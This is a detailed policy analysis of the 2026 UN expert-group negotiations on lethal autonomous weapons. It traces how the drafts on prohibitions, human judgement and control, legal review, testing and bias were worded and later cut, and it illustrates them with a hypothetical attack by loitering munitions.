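In August the ICRC accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two further rules. The first would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the CCW's amended protocol on mines. The ban would cover a sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters a zone, or a small drone that searches for people in a certain uniform. It would not cover a munition that searches for tanks, even though the crew might die.

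The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon of this kind would not pose a significant risk of violations. The weapon might hit civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, all of whom are legally protected from attack. Unlike a tank, which stays recognizable for as long as it works, a soldier can gain legal protection within a second by dropping a rifle and raising both hands. The ICRC also fears that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

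Israel answered that existing IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and is sufficient to regulate them. Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing arguments for new prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. A reasonable argument for this position is that the law already protects a surrendering soldier, so a weapon that cannot recognise surrender is already unlawful wherever someone is likely to surrender to it. A complete ban would also rule out uses that may be lawful, such as a sentry gun guarding a strip of land that no civilian can reach.

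Israel is right that existing law protects a surrendering soldier. But each state decides for itself, usually in secret, whether its software can recognise that he is surrendering. A ban on the whole class of weapon would not depend on that decision. The CCW's parties accepted a rule of this kind in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons outright rather than leaving each army to apply the general rule on unnecessary suffering. The ICRC's argument would be somewhat weaker if software could reliably recognise surrender, but it remains the better one until the states that rely on existing law show that software can do so.

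The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the group on 3 September that states must prohibit anti-personnel systems when they negotiate a treaty, according to the United Nations transcript. The group did not adopt the proposal. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which the ICRC published on its law and policy blog on 3 December, also calls for the prohibition.

### The bus that carried soldiers

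The ICRC's second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use, so they can lose that status in a way that a tank does not. For example, a civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but not after they get off and it returns to its ordinary route. If a weapon then strikes the bus based on the earlier classification, it kills civilians.

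The ICRC presented this as a return to earlier drafts, including the December one. The December clause, however, restricts the weapons to "military objects", without the words "by nature". Read literally, it would still let the bus count as a military object while the soldiers were on board.

The argument that existing law is enough is stronger here than it was for people. An attacker must already take feasible precautions to verify a target, and must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. But a weapon that nobody is watching cannot alert anyone that the soldiers have left the bus. The ICRC's rule would avoid this problem by limiting the weapon to targets unlikely to change status.

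The restriction would cover fewer attacks than one might expect. If an officer picks out a particular bus and sends a munition after it, the munition falls outside the definition in paragraph 25, so the restriction does not apply. It would apply if the officer told the munition to look for any bus of a type the enemy uses, which is clearly the more dangerous instruction. The definition therefore weakens the ICRC's own example, because the proposed rule would not protect the passengers if someone had chosen the individual bus, even if the munition then took an hour to reach it.

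The rule could also hinder defence against the cheap commercial drones carrying explosives that armies now face. An automatic gun may be the only weapon quick enough to shoot them down, yet a commercial drone is arguably not military by nature, even with a grenade attached. The limit makes sense for weapons that search for targets on the ground, but it would need an exception for anti-drone guns.

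### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

Many delegations wanted the elements to follow a two-tier approach, which Switzerland described as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". States would give up the systems that nobody can use acceptably and accept conditions on the others, such as limits on where and for how long they operate.

On 3 September the group argued about how to word the first tier. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used", which it considered a better style for an expert group's report. India sympathised and also wanted to drop "in all circumstances". Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru defended the original, and several pointed out that the convention itself uses the language of prohibition. Norway conceded that both versions required more or less the same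 thing, but thought an element for a future instrument should be a clear prohibition. In den Bosch agreed with Russia that the change was stylistic and ended the discussion to avoid hearing, as he put it, 41 statements.

Russia seems to have got the wording it wanted, since Türkiye the next afternoon listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those containing "must". The two versions are the same instruction for a soldier. The change may matter slightly more in a negotiation, because "must not be used" is easier to treat as a reminder of existing law than as the first item on a list of bans.

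The draft's two-tier structure, which combines prohibitions and regulations, had wide support. Bonnie Docherty called it "a valuable framework" in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September. The US delegate also thought the revised draft dealt well with the need for both prohibitions and regulations.

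The first tier contains very little. Paragraph 31 bans only what is already illegal, and a government is unlikely to announce that its own new weapon is illegal. The protocol on blinding lasers, by contrast, bans a weapon that an inspector could recognise. Paragraph 32 is more demanding, but it limits when a system may be used and does not rule out any type of system. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would have added a recognisable class of weapon to the first tier. On 3 September, Stop Killer Robots asked states to prohibit another class, all systems that people cannot use in line with the measures for human control.

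## Control and human judgement

The measures for human control belong to the second tier, which sets conditions on autonomous weapons that states may still use. They come at the end of a short series of paragraphs on the human role, which opens with a rule that the weapons must only be used lawfully. The series was numbered 35 to 38 in July and 34 to 37 on 3 September. By the afternoon of 4 September, the measures were in paragraph 36.

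According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the preparatory committee a week later that the adopted version requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise the two, and contains "relevant measures in this regard". The drafts and the passages that delegates read out during the final week show more of the wording than this paraphrase does.

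### What the two terms mean

Human judgement covers the decisions that the law of armed conflict assigns to people, such as whether an object is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Control is whatever makes the weapon act in line with those decisions. For example, an officer exercises judgement when she concludes that a munition would be too dangerous near a village, and control when she ends its search area two kilometres short of the village.

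According to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom's delegate said on the afternoon of 1 September that people judge the expected effects of an attack, and that control measures then put that judgement into effect. Pakistan cited a statement by the African group that judgement comes first and informs control.

Control may be direct or indirect. An operator who watches a munition's video feed and can call off the attack has direct control. Indirect control works through limits that people set beforehand, such as a search area, a time limit or a list of target types. Sweden also counted control through technical systems as control.

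Few participants demanded constant supervision. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said it does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. Sri Lanka was the main exception. Its delegate called the word "indirect" a critical loophole that would reduce human control to programming the weapon before the mission.

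Ireland said that the longer a weapon operates alone, the wider the gap between a person's judgement and the use of force, and that a single decision before launch gradually loses its meaning. Norway added that the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change.

### How the wording changed

Sweden recalled that the group had for years discussed "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners still use. Sweden and Belgium already saw "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise. In den Bosch wrote a background paper on the second phrase in May 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) noted in a statement to an online consultation that his first two questions to delegates concerned whether direct control is necessary.

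In the December 2025 rolling text, paragraph III.6 of GGE on LAWS still said that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. The United States had objected to "context-appropriate" because nobody had explained it. By July the main sentence no longer included the adjective, and a separate paragraph listed the factors that people should consider, including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. The US delegate thought this paragraph was a good place to explain the old phrase. Sri Lanka worried that an army could cite the operational context to justify less control.

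On 11 August, in den Bosch suggested reversing the order to "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations transcript, he explained on 1 September that several delegations found the word "human" directly before "control" ambiguous. Israel said that the older phrase was easily read as continuous human control over the system. The United States said that the group had never agreed on the term "human control" and that weapons had contained automated measures of control for decades.

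Pakistan gave the best answer to this, arguing that control is as human as judgement because people draw the boundary, limit the duration, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. A text that applies "human" only to judgement could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Portugal, Cuba and Belgium had similar concerns, and China also preferred the original order.

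To compensate for the change, In den Bosch proposed a second sentence, under which "human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly", provided they determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the weapon's use will comply with IHL. The first half of that sentence answered most of Pakistan's objection.

The United States and Israel thought the second half required too much, since existing law contains no duty to make a specific determination of legality before each use. Norway and Pakistan thought it was too weak, because a commander could meet the condition by deciding in good faith before launch that everything would be lawful, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards.

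Ireland proposed a replacement under which people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". The proposal stated that this did not mean constant direct control, but Singapore still read "throughout" as requiring it. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway replied that the duty would apply only when the law calls for a judgement, and that a person must then be able to apply the result to the weapon.

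By then the positions were closer than they sounded, because the United States had itself suggested that people need to give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this and said the remaining difference was between care and capacity. "Care is a standard of conduct", its delegate said, whereas capacity is an ability to act. A commander who takes care may still have launched a weapon that he cannot influence.

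In den Bosch told delegates at the end of that day that they were "not in a very comfortable position" on these paragraphs. According to the United Nations transcript, he said on 3 September that many found his new version of the main paragraph acceptable but that some still had concerns. He moved the discussion to an informal meeting that evening.

The reversed order stayed in the text. Türkiye used it the next afternoon when it spoke of references throughout the text, and the Chair used it when he presented the adopted report. The Chair also said that the text specifies how people exercise control, which suggests that a sentence about direct and indirect control stayed in too. He did not mention a duty to retain the capacity to intervene.

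The change of order is probably less important than the argument over it makes it seem. The United States is right that a timer that shuts a munition down is a form of control, even though no person is involved at that moment. The important point is that a person chose the time limit for a reason connected to the attack. Losing an Irish-style duty would matter more, because the paragraphs would then permit a commander to make one judgement and lose any means of acting on a second.

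### The December list of measures

The December draft had five measures, lettered A to E, through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. Several measures combined more than one idea, so the table lists each idea separately and tracks it through to adoption. The last column is based on accounts of what the group removed on the final night.

| Measure in December 2025 | Changes before the last night | Outcome |
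|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command and control | Separated from the next two measures on 3 September | Probably kept |
| A human assessment of legal obligations, in particular the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets | Kept in a subparagraph of its own with the next measure | Probably removed |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Kept with the legal assessment | Removed |
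| Limits on types of target, duration and area | Reworded | Probably kept in some form |
| A limit on the number of engagements | The Chair suggested deletion on 11 August | Probably gone |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system without a human | Reworded at least twice; still in paragraph 36(d) on 4 September | Not among the reported cuts |
| Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Reworded | Not among the reported cuts |
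| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Gone by 1 September | Absent |

A chain of command means that someone has authority over the weapon and answers for its use. China considered the word "responsible" subjective but was willing to accept it. The United States at first wanted to move the chain-of-command measure to the paragraphs on accountability, but later counted it among the few measures that are always necessary.

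Most people would recognise the limits on targets, duration and area as control over an autonomous weapon, but the text gives no figures for them. The ICRC stressed that the draft set no maximum area or time, and that its wording was mild, requiring only that a user "can" limit the effects. The United States wanted stronger wording on this point. Its delegate thought "can" was inadequate because people need to limit the effects, and he proposed measures that "define or restrict" the scale, duration and geographic scope of an operation. China found limits on scale, time and area too restrictive and preferred to keep only the limits on types of target.

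The number of engagements is the number of times a weapon may attack before a person has to authorise more. In den Bosch thought the general reference to the scale of an operation already covered it. Türkiye said the number was impractical to set in advance when many platforms attack together. Italy feared that armies would respond to a cap by buying more systems. Norway accepted that "scale" included the number but wanted the guidance to be concrete. Ireland valued the limit on engagements as one of the few in the text on how long a human decision can stand in for later ones.

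Norway, Ireland and the others who wanted to restore the numerical cap had the better argument. Unlike a limit on area, a cap forces a pause in which somebody can look at what the weapon has hit. Italy's worry is valid if the cap applies to each machine, but a commander could apply it to the whole attack. The Chair did not mention restoring the cap when he went through his changes on 3 September.

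The United States objected to the phrase "in a timely manner" in the text on deactivation because IHL sets no general time limits on weapons. Borrowing from the CCW's protocol on mines, it proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralise a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose. It also proposed a new measure for redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement where feasible. This would have partly addressed Ireland's concern about time, although the feasibility condition leaves a large exception for munitions without a radio link.

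The loss of the perimeter clause probably makes little difference on its own, because a limit on geographical area has much the same effect. No other limit had a similar effect to the restriction to military objects, which the ICRC wanted to narrow to objects that are military by nature.

### Who reviews the target?

Three weeks after the adoption, the Washington Post reported on what American and Russian diplomats had removed from the text on the last day. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement on AI* (2026), which relays the Post's report, lists among the deletions a requirement that people verify military targets identified by AI before a strike. Tan (2026), in the Chinese news agency Xinhua's article *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, describes the same deletion as human review of targets determined by an AI system.

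The December draft had no explicit rule that a person must approve every target. Such a rule would have been odd, because a weapon whose operator checks each target before it fires falls outside the definition in paragraph 25. The closest provision required a human assessment of legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions". A person had to examine what the weapon's targeting would lead to, but could do so before launch and for the attack as a whole.

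Other evidence points to this clause. On 3 September the Chair split a subparagraph in two because some delegations thought its essential part was the beginning. The transcript doesn't give the subparagraph's letter, but the limit on mission parameters moved from C to D in the same draft, so the subparagraph he split came before that limit in the text. Two days earlier, Israel had asked to keep only the first part of A, on the chain of command. The Chair kept the rest as a separate measure because, he said, many considered it essential. Separating it may have made the clause easier to delete.

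The US delegation had also explained its objection in advance. It said the necessary assessment was "not one of legal obligation" but of the anticipated effects of using the weapon, including expected civilian deaths and injuries, and it proposed a subparagraph to that effect. The group may have replaced the old clause with this subparagraph. If so, people must still estimate the harm, but the text no longer specifies that a human must apply the law to the weapon's targeting. Human Rights Watch did not list the legal assessment among the cuts, which would fit a replacement better than a deletion.

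Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that the changes could mean machines make life-and-death decisions "without human control". Her warning goes further than the deletion of the clause justifies, because the clause never gave a person a veto over each target and an attacker must still do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

The deletion still matters, because armies increasingly use software to plan attacks as well as to carry them out. A program may give a commander a target profile, a search area and an estimate of civilian harm, and the commander may approve all three in a few seconds. The December clause would have made it difficult to call that approval a human assessment. Without the clause, the argument depends on whether a more careful check was feasible, which an army can dispute much more easily.

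The US position is a little surprising, since the country's own policy has contained similar provisions. Tan, following the Post, writes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons includes several, such as reliance on human judgement in checking autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days, and no new version was public by late September. The US delegation may have wanted to keep a national policy from becoming an international standard, or to avoid endorsing a rule that the Pentagon was about to change.

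### Ethical considerations

The same December clause called for "due regard for ethical considerations". Human Rights Watch and NV both report that the final version omits this.

The phrase concerned attacks that are lawful but that a decent officer might still refuse to order, such as one on soldiers who pose no immediate danger. Software can at best keep an attack within the law, but a person can judge an attack legal and still call it off. This is much of the reason many governments want to keep people involved.

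Several delegations supported the reference on 1 September. Italy traced it to the group's Guiding Principles, and Cameroon wanted the text to take account of ethical risks. Israel objected that the subparagraph confusingly mixed legal and ethical assessments with the chain of command. The United Arab Emirates was flexible but wanted a clear distinction between law and ethics, so that nobody could derive new legal duties from ethics.

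The Emirati concern is fair, but the group could have met it by adding one sentence that separated ethical considerations from legal obligations. "Due regard" would have required a commander only to think about the ethical considerations. The Martens clause keeps some ethical language in the general part of the text, but it would not lead a commander to reconsider an attack that the treaties allow.

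### Weapons that change their own instructions

Mission parameters are the instructions that define a weapon's task, such as where it may search, for how long, and what counts as a target. If a system can rewrite them during the mission, the limits a person set beforehand no longer provide much control. The December draft therefore said that the system must not be able to "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

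By the final session, the test was whether a person had executed or authorised the change. The Chair also proposed dropping the words "while active in an operational context" because he thought unauthorised changes were undesirable at any time. Türkiye wanted the words restored, arguing that a system under electronic attack may lose contact with its operators and still need some freedom to defend itself, navigate safely and finish its mission. On 3 September, the Chair replaced "substantially" with "material", which he considered technically clearer, though neither word came with a number or an example.

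Belgium pointed out that the draft allowed any human to authorise a change, so a weapon could in theory send its request to an employee of the manufacturer. It wanted the text to specify a person operating the system. Italy supported the limit because it would restrict systems that continue to learn after activation.

Israel proposed to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. The rule would then have added nothing, because such use is already unlawful, and its purpose was to stop the weapon from deciding for itself whether a change would violate IHL. China feared that the rule would require constant human control. The United States said it had raised concerns about the subparagraph for months and still found it problematic "from both a practical and legal perspective".

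The limit was still in the text on the afternoon of 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised. The letter (d) suggests that three measures still came before it, so the human legal assessment was probably still in the text then.

That transcript ends when the meeting was suspended, before the evening's changes. Neither NV nor Tan lists the mission-parameter limit among the deletions. Human Rights Watch does not list it either, and that omission is some evidence that the limit was kept, because the organization's delegate, Bonnie Docherty, had named it in a statement on 1 September as one of the points the group must retain. The limit therefore probably survived, but the evidence is weaker than it would be for a measure the United States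 had accepted, and the wording may have changed that night.

### A requirement, or a reminder of existing law?

In den Bosch calls the result "a requirement", and Human Rights Watch reads it the same way. Ireland's delegate had said during the last week that if the measures became optional, the text would lose its main added value and would only restate IHL.

The opposing states were content with a restatement. The United States said that control and human judgement are components of complying with IHL and should not be legal rules or standards of their own. Australia considered them a means of compliance. South Korea and Israel saw the measures as examples from which a state may choose, and Israel wanted to add "where appropriate". Türkiye made a similar reservation before the adoption. Russia told the preparatory committee afterwards that "specific forms and methods of such control should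 be left up to states".

These readings overlap more than the speeches suggest, because a restatement of existing law can still contain a real duty. The ICRC also regards control over a weapon's effects as part of existing law, and therefore concludes that all the measures are required, though their details vary from case to case. Denmark accepted that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but said that using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement.

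The drafting history favours the permissive reading of the measures. The December text said that states "should ensure" control through the listed measures. In his August version, the Chair deliberately avoided verbs such as "must" and "should" and wrote that the measures "include inter alia" the items on the list. Norway called this clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan preferred a mandatory list but could accept the ambiguity. A state that skips one of the measures could say that it was only an example, and that would be hard to disprove.

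Even so, the United States said three things are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and measures that limit harm to civilians. A state would need all three, though how thorough each one is would depend on what is feasible. A government that deploys an autonomous weapon with none of them could hardly defend itself by citing the most sceptical participants. Beyond this minimum, each state is largely free to choose its methods.

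### Twelve munitions over 64 square kilometres

Suppose a commander wants to destroy mobile rocket launchers in an area of 8 by 8 kilometres. She has twelve loitering munitions, each able to search for two hours and strike once. She does not know where the launchers are, so she gives the munitions a target profile and lets them search. The munitions fall within the definition because she has chosen a class of target and not a specific group of launchers.

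The square also contains farms. Suppose there are four launchers and 100 farm trucks, and the software recognises every launcher but mistakes one truck in fifty for a launcher. It will find six matches on average, two of them trucks. Twelve munitions are more than enough to hit all six.

If her state followed the December draft, someone in the chain of command would have to assess this before launch. That person would need to know what else in the square resembles a launcher and apply the rules on distinction and proportionality to the likely mistakes. If they estimated that a third of the strikes would hit farm trucks, they ought to stop or change the attack.

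The commander could change it by cutting the farms out of the search area or by shortening the search. For example, she could send the munitions in three groups of four, each for forty minutes, and check new pictures between groups. Her information would then be at most forty minutes old instead of two hours, but each munition would have to search three times as much ground. She could also cap the number of engagements at three. If the munitions find their matches in random order, on average one of the first three strikes would hit a truck, and she would have a chance to notice before authorising more.

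After ninety minutes without a match, the software might calculate that it should extend the search by a kilometre on every side. That would increase the area from 64 to 100 square kilometres, which is surely a significant change, so under the December draft a person would have to approve it. The same would apply if the software relaxed its standard for recognising a launcher. At the end of the two hours, any munitions that nobody could recall would have to shut down or destroy themselves.

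Under the adopted text, the commander must still comply with IHL and with the test of foreseeable effects in paragraph 32. Even on the American reading, she needs a chain of command, an estimate of the expected harm and a way to reduce it. Because two of the six expected strikes would hit trucks, a careful commander would probably redraw the square under either text.

A less careful commander has more freedom under the adopted text. He may let a planning program estimate the harm, accept its estimate and launch all twelve munitions at once. He would remain responsible for the result, but he could argue that the program's estimate counted as the assessment and that he had exercised control by setting the square and the two hours. If the August deletion stood, nothing in the list would specifically direct him to consider a cap on strikes. If the mission-parameter limit survived, his munitions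 could not enlarge the square by themselves, though they could presumably swerve to avoid gunfire, which Türkiye's reading allows.

If the group adopted the American wording on deactivation, the munitions would instead have to be neutralised, where feasible, once they no longer served their military purpose. If a launcher were still hidden in the square after two hours, the munitions would arguably still serve that purpose. The time limit would then come from the commander's own order or the munitions' battery life.

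Suppose she has solved the problem of the trucks, but a ceasefire is due to begin in an hour and the launchers are already withdrawing. The attack may still be lawful, since the crews have not surrendered and the launchers remain military targets. The December draft would have required someone to give due regard to whether killing the crews was right in these circumstances. The adopted text omits this from its list of measures, though she may still consider the question.

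## Legal review, testing and accountability

Paragraphs 37 to 45 of the adopted text concern the work that the commander with the twelve munitions depends on others to do. An engineer trained the software, a tester measured how often it mistakes a truck for a launcher, and a government lawyer decided that the army could lawfully use it. If a munition kills a farmer, someone else has to find out why.

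According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that these paragraphs contain "a broad range of risk mitigation measures" for different stages of a weapon's life. He said the measures are based on a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Measures on responsibility and accountability follow.

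The table traces the measures from the December 2025 draft. The last column combines the Chair's description with the cuts that Human Rights Watch reported. The paragraph on legal reviews was number 38 in July, 39 in the Chair's August suggestions, 38 again on 3 September and 37 a day later.

| Measure | December 2025 | Changes up to 3 September | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons | States "should" conduct one | States "must", in accordance with their legal obligations | Kept |
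| Review of modified weapons | If the impact is "significant" | August: "substantial". September: "material" | Not among the reported cuts |
| Testing and evaluation | Includes "realistic simulations" | July: realistic and variable environments. August: neither adjective | Probably kept |
| Guidance and training | For the chain of command and operators | Reworded | Probably kept |
| Measures against bias | "As much as possible" | Little change | Probably kept |
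| Understanding of the weapon | Its capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood" | Its use and effects "can be understood" | Kept |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | In the July draft; explained further on 3 September | Removed |

### Reviewing a new weapon

In a legal review, a state checks whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. The reviewers, usually lawyers in the defence ministry, ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target. They may approve it with conditions, such as keeping it away from towns.

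A rifle is fairly easy to review because the soldier who fires it decides whom to shoot. With an autonomous weapon, software makes part of that decision, so reviewers need test results to know how well it distinguishes a launcher from a truck, which they can't learn from a technical drawing.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to conduct a legal review when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. Most states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not. The December draft recommended reviews to all states, "in addition to their legal obligations". *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' statement to the March session, asked the group to delete that phrase because the campaign wanted a treaty to make the whole list obligatory.

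Under the Chair's August version, states instead "must" conduct reviews in accordance with their legal obligations. This requirement is arguably weaker despite the stronger verb, because a government outside the protocol could read the December sentence as advice to itself but can read the August one as a reminder to other governments. On 3 September, In den Bosch amended the paragraph again to address "concerns over varying national obligations", according to the United Nations transcript. The paragraph still contained "must" the next afternoon, when Türkiye recorded its understanding that the word refers only to existing duties.

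Ukraine disputed that reviews concern only the protocol's members. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, its delegate said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some members have none, and he called reviews an emerging standard of international law. He is right that membership does not reliably show whether a state reviews its weapons. However, a government may review its weapons by choice without accepting that the law requires it.

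The United Kingdom wanted the paragraph's first sentence to stay close to the group's 2019 Guiding Principle on legal reviews. Its delegate saw particular value in the second sentence, which encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily. Governments rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot easily tell a thorough one from a formality. Some officials already compare methods at expert meetings that Australia began convening in 2023, but the drafts do not require a state to show anyone a particular review.

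Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removes references to design and development. If the group also removed "study" and "development" from the review paragraph, as Türkiye wanted, a state outside the protocol could follow the text and still wait to review a weapon until it is about to buy the finished product, when rejecting it would be expensive.

In December, the general sentence on design followed the measures for human control. By August it had moved to the end of the elements, as paragraph 48. Spain thought the paragraph's new reference to "other possible measures" left the text very open-ended. On 3 September, In den Bosch tried to clarify what the paragraph did not cover. The group probably dropped it the next day, since the 3 September draft ended at paragraph 47 and the adopted elements end at paragraph 45.

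Reviewers also have to decide which components count as part of a weapon. The adopted definition, which Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!, covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". In a networked force, one drone may photograph a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and a launcher near the vehicle may fire. The next attack may involve another drone and another launcher, so it may be impossible to list every combination in advance.

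Sari says the older phrase "functionally integrated" set a narrower limit. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as a component merely because it can contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review it under Article 36. Sari considers this breadth "not necessarily a flaw", but finds it unclear whether the group intended this effect on reviews. A non-binding description cannot change what Article 36 covers, so the question would matter mainly if a treaty adopted the same definition for its own rule on reviews.

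### Reviewing a weapon again after a change

Unlike a gun's mechanism, which may stay the same for decades, a munition's software can be changed within hours. The December draft therefore recommended a further review of any development or modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

This provision did not have consensus when the group discussed it on 2 September. According to the United Nations transcript, Spain noted that some delegations wanted to delete it. In response to an argument that it duplicated the paragraph's first provision, Ukraine's delegate said that the first covers new weapons and the second covers changes to existing ones. This distinction probably explains some of the resistance. Article 36 refers to a "new weapon", so a government that accepted reviews only as a restatement of existing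 law had less reason to accept an express rule on existing weapons.

Delegations also disagreed about the threshold. By August "significant" had become "substantial", which Belgium, Mexico and others disliked. The United Kingdom proposed "material" because lawyers who conduct reviews know that standard better, and Mozambique thought it clearer. None of the three words sets a numerical threshold. Peru, Panama, Spain and Ukraine wanted to keep the provision, and Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, called it a valuable contribution to the practice of legal reviews.

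In den Bosch adopted "material" throughout the text on 3 September and hoped that his changes would make the whole paragraph acceptable to everyone, so the provision was probably still in the draft with a day and a half left. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the later cuts, but this is only modest evidence that it survived, since a campaign group might well have overlooked a technical subparagraph.

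Suppose the army with the twelve munitions receives a software update. The old version mistook one truck in fifty for a launcher, or two of the 100 in the square. The enemy then starts hiding launchers under nets, and the old version misses them, so the manufacturer retrains the software on pictures of covered launchers. The new version finds all four launchers again, but it now mistakes one truck in twenty for a launcher, because farmers cover their loads with tarpaulins. On average, it will find nine matches in the square, five of them trucks.

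Under the December draft, the state should review the munition again, because the update changes how the weapon identifies targets and more than doubles the expected number of strikes on trucks, which is significant on any reasonable view. The reviewers might approve the new version for open desert but forbid its use near farms. If the error rate instead rose only from one in fifty to one in forty-five, the expected number of trucks hit would rise from 2 to about 2.2, and it would be unclear under the draft whether that increase was significant. A correction to the battery display would need no review.

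The state can apply this rule only if it has tested the update properly. A manufacturer that tried both versions only on pictures of launchers would see only improvement, and an official could conclude in good faith that no review was needed. The limit on changes to mission parameters doesn't help either, because engineers, not the weapon itself, made this change.

Under the adopted text, the answer depends on what happened to the provision. If it survived in its 3 September form, the update clearly has a material impact and calls for a review, although a state outside the protocol may say it has no obligation to conduct one. If the group deleted the provision, the question is whether the updated munition counts as a new weapon. Lawyers commonly treat a weapon as new if a modification changes how it works. That view is better here because the earlier reviewers approved the munition based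 on an error rate that no longer holds. A government that wanted to field the update quickly would reply that the airframe, warhead and name have not changed.

### Testing, training and bias

The December draft recommended testing that included "realistic simulations" of how forces would use the weapon. According to the ICRC, the July version called for tests in realistic and variable operational environments. By August the text no longer included the words "realistic" and "variable", and several delegations tried to restore them on 2 September.

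Mexico's delegate wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of combat. Utrecht University warned that without the word "variable", a state could test a weapon in a few environments that had little to do with its actual use. The university proposed "representative and anticipated operational environments", with simulation as one possible method. The United Kingdom asked for simulations only "when necessary", since a state might establish a weapon's performance by other means. Spain would have accepted "testing and evaluation" alone.

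The British point is sound, because a live trial can be better evidence than a simulation. But the test environment matters more than the method. A very realistic test in an empty desert would not reveal that the munition confuses tarpaulins with camouflage nets. Utrecht's wording would have required someone to consider farms as one of the environments where the munition might be used.

The drafts also recommended guidance, training and instructions for people in the chain of command. The United Kingdom wanted the text to mention operators in particular. A separate provision, placed with the accountability measures in December, added understandable controls and displays, and training in what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do. The commander, for example, would learn that the new software makes more mistakes near farms.

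Two further measures concern bias. Software has a data bias if the examples it learned from differ systematically from conditions in the field. For instance, if every truck in the training pictures was white and local farmers drive green army-surplus vehicles, the weapon may classify the farmers as soldiers. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine too much because it is usually right. Nobody approves each target of an autonomous weapon, so this bias is mostly a danger before launch, when a commander may accept a program's estimate of civilian harm without checking it.

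Under the December text, states were to prevent and mitigate both biases "as much as possible". Peru preferred "to the extent feasible" for data bias, which is closer to the wording of the rule of precautions. Ukraine wanted to replace "should" with "must", arguing that reducing bias is part of taking precautions and therefore already a duty. Ukraine's argument is persuasive for biases an army knows about or could easily find, but it is less clear that existing law requires an army to search its training data for biases nobody suspects.

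According to the United Nations transcript, Armenia welcomed the safeguards on bias in the draft of 3 September. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch had asked states to preserve them, and it did not later report their removal.

### The four deleted terms

According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and also set requirements for traceability and explainability.

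Predictability is how accurately people can forecast what a system will do in given conditions. If testers expect five false matches among 100 trucks and find four to six in each test, they can predict the munition's overall performance fairly well.

Reliability is how consistently a system does its job under stated conditions, and engineers usually express it as a failure rate. A system can be predictable without being reliable, like a camera that always fails in fog and is installed on a foggy coast. Software that classifies 99 vehicles in 100 correctly is reliable by many standards, but its individual mistakes are unpredictable if nobody knows what causes them.

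A system is traceable if engineers can reconstruct how it produced an output. They need to know which data trained the software, which version was running and what the sensor recorded. The United Kingdom told the group that the word "traceable" does not generally mean tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker.

Explainability means that a person can find out, in terms they can use, why the system gave a particular answer. An explanation might be that the software matched the straight edge of a tarpaulin with the launch rail of a rocket launcher. The United Kingdom thought the two ideas were so close that it suggested keeping only "explainability". That would have lost something, because a person can use a log to prove which version was running even if nobody can explain its answer.

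The main objection was that the four words are not legal terms. In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms under IHL and saw no shared interpretation of them. The US delegate did not single out the words that day, but he wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not one, a broader demand that would cover them.

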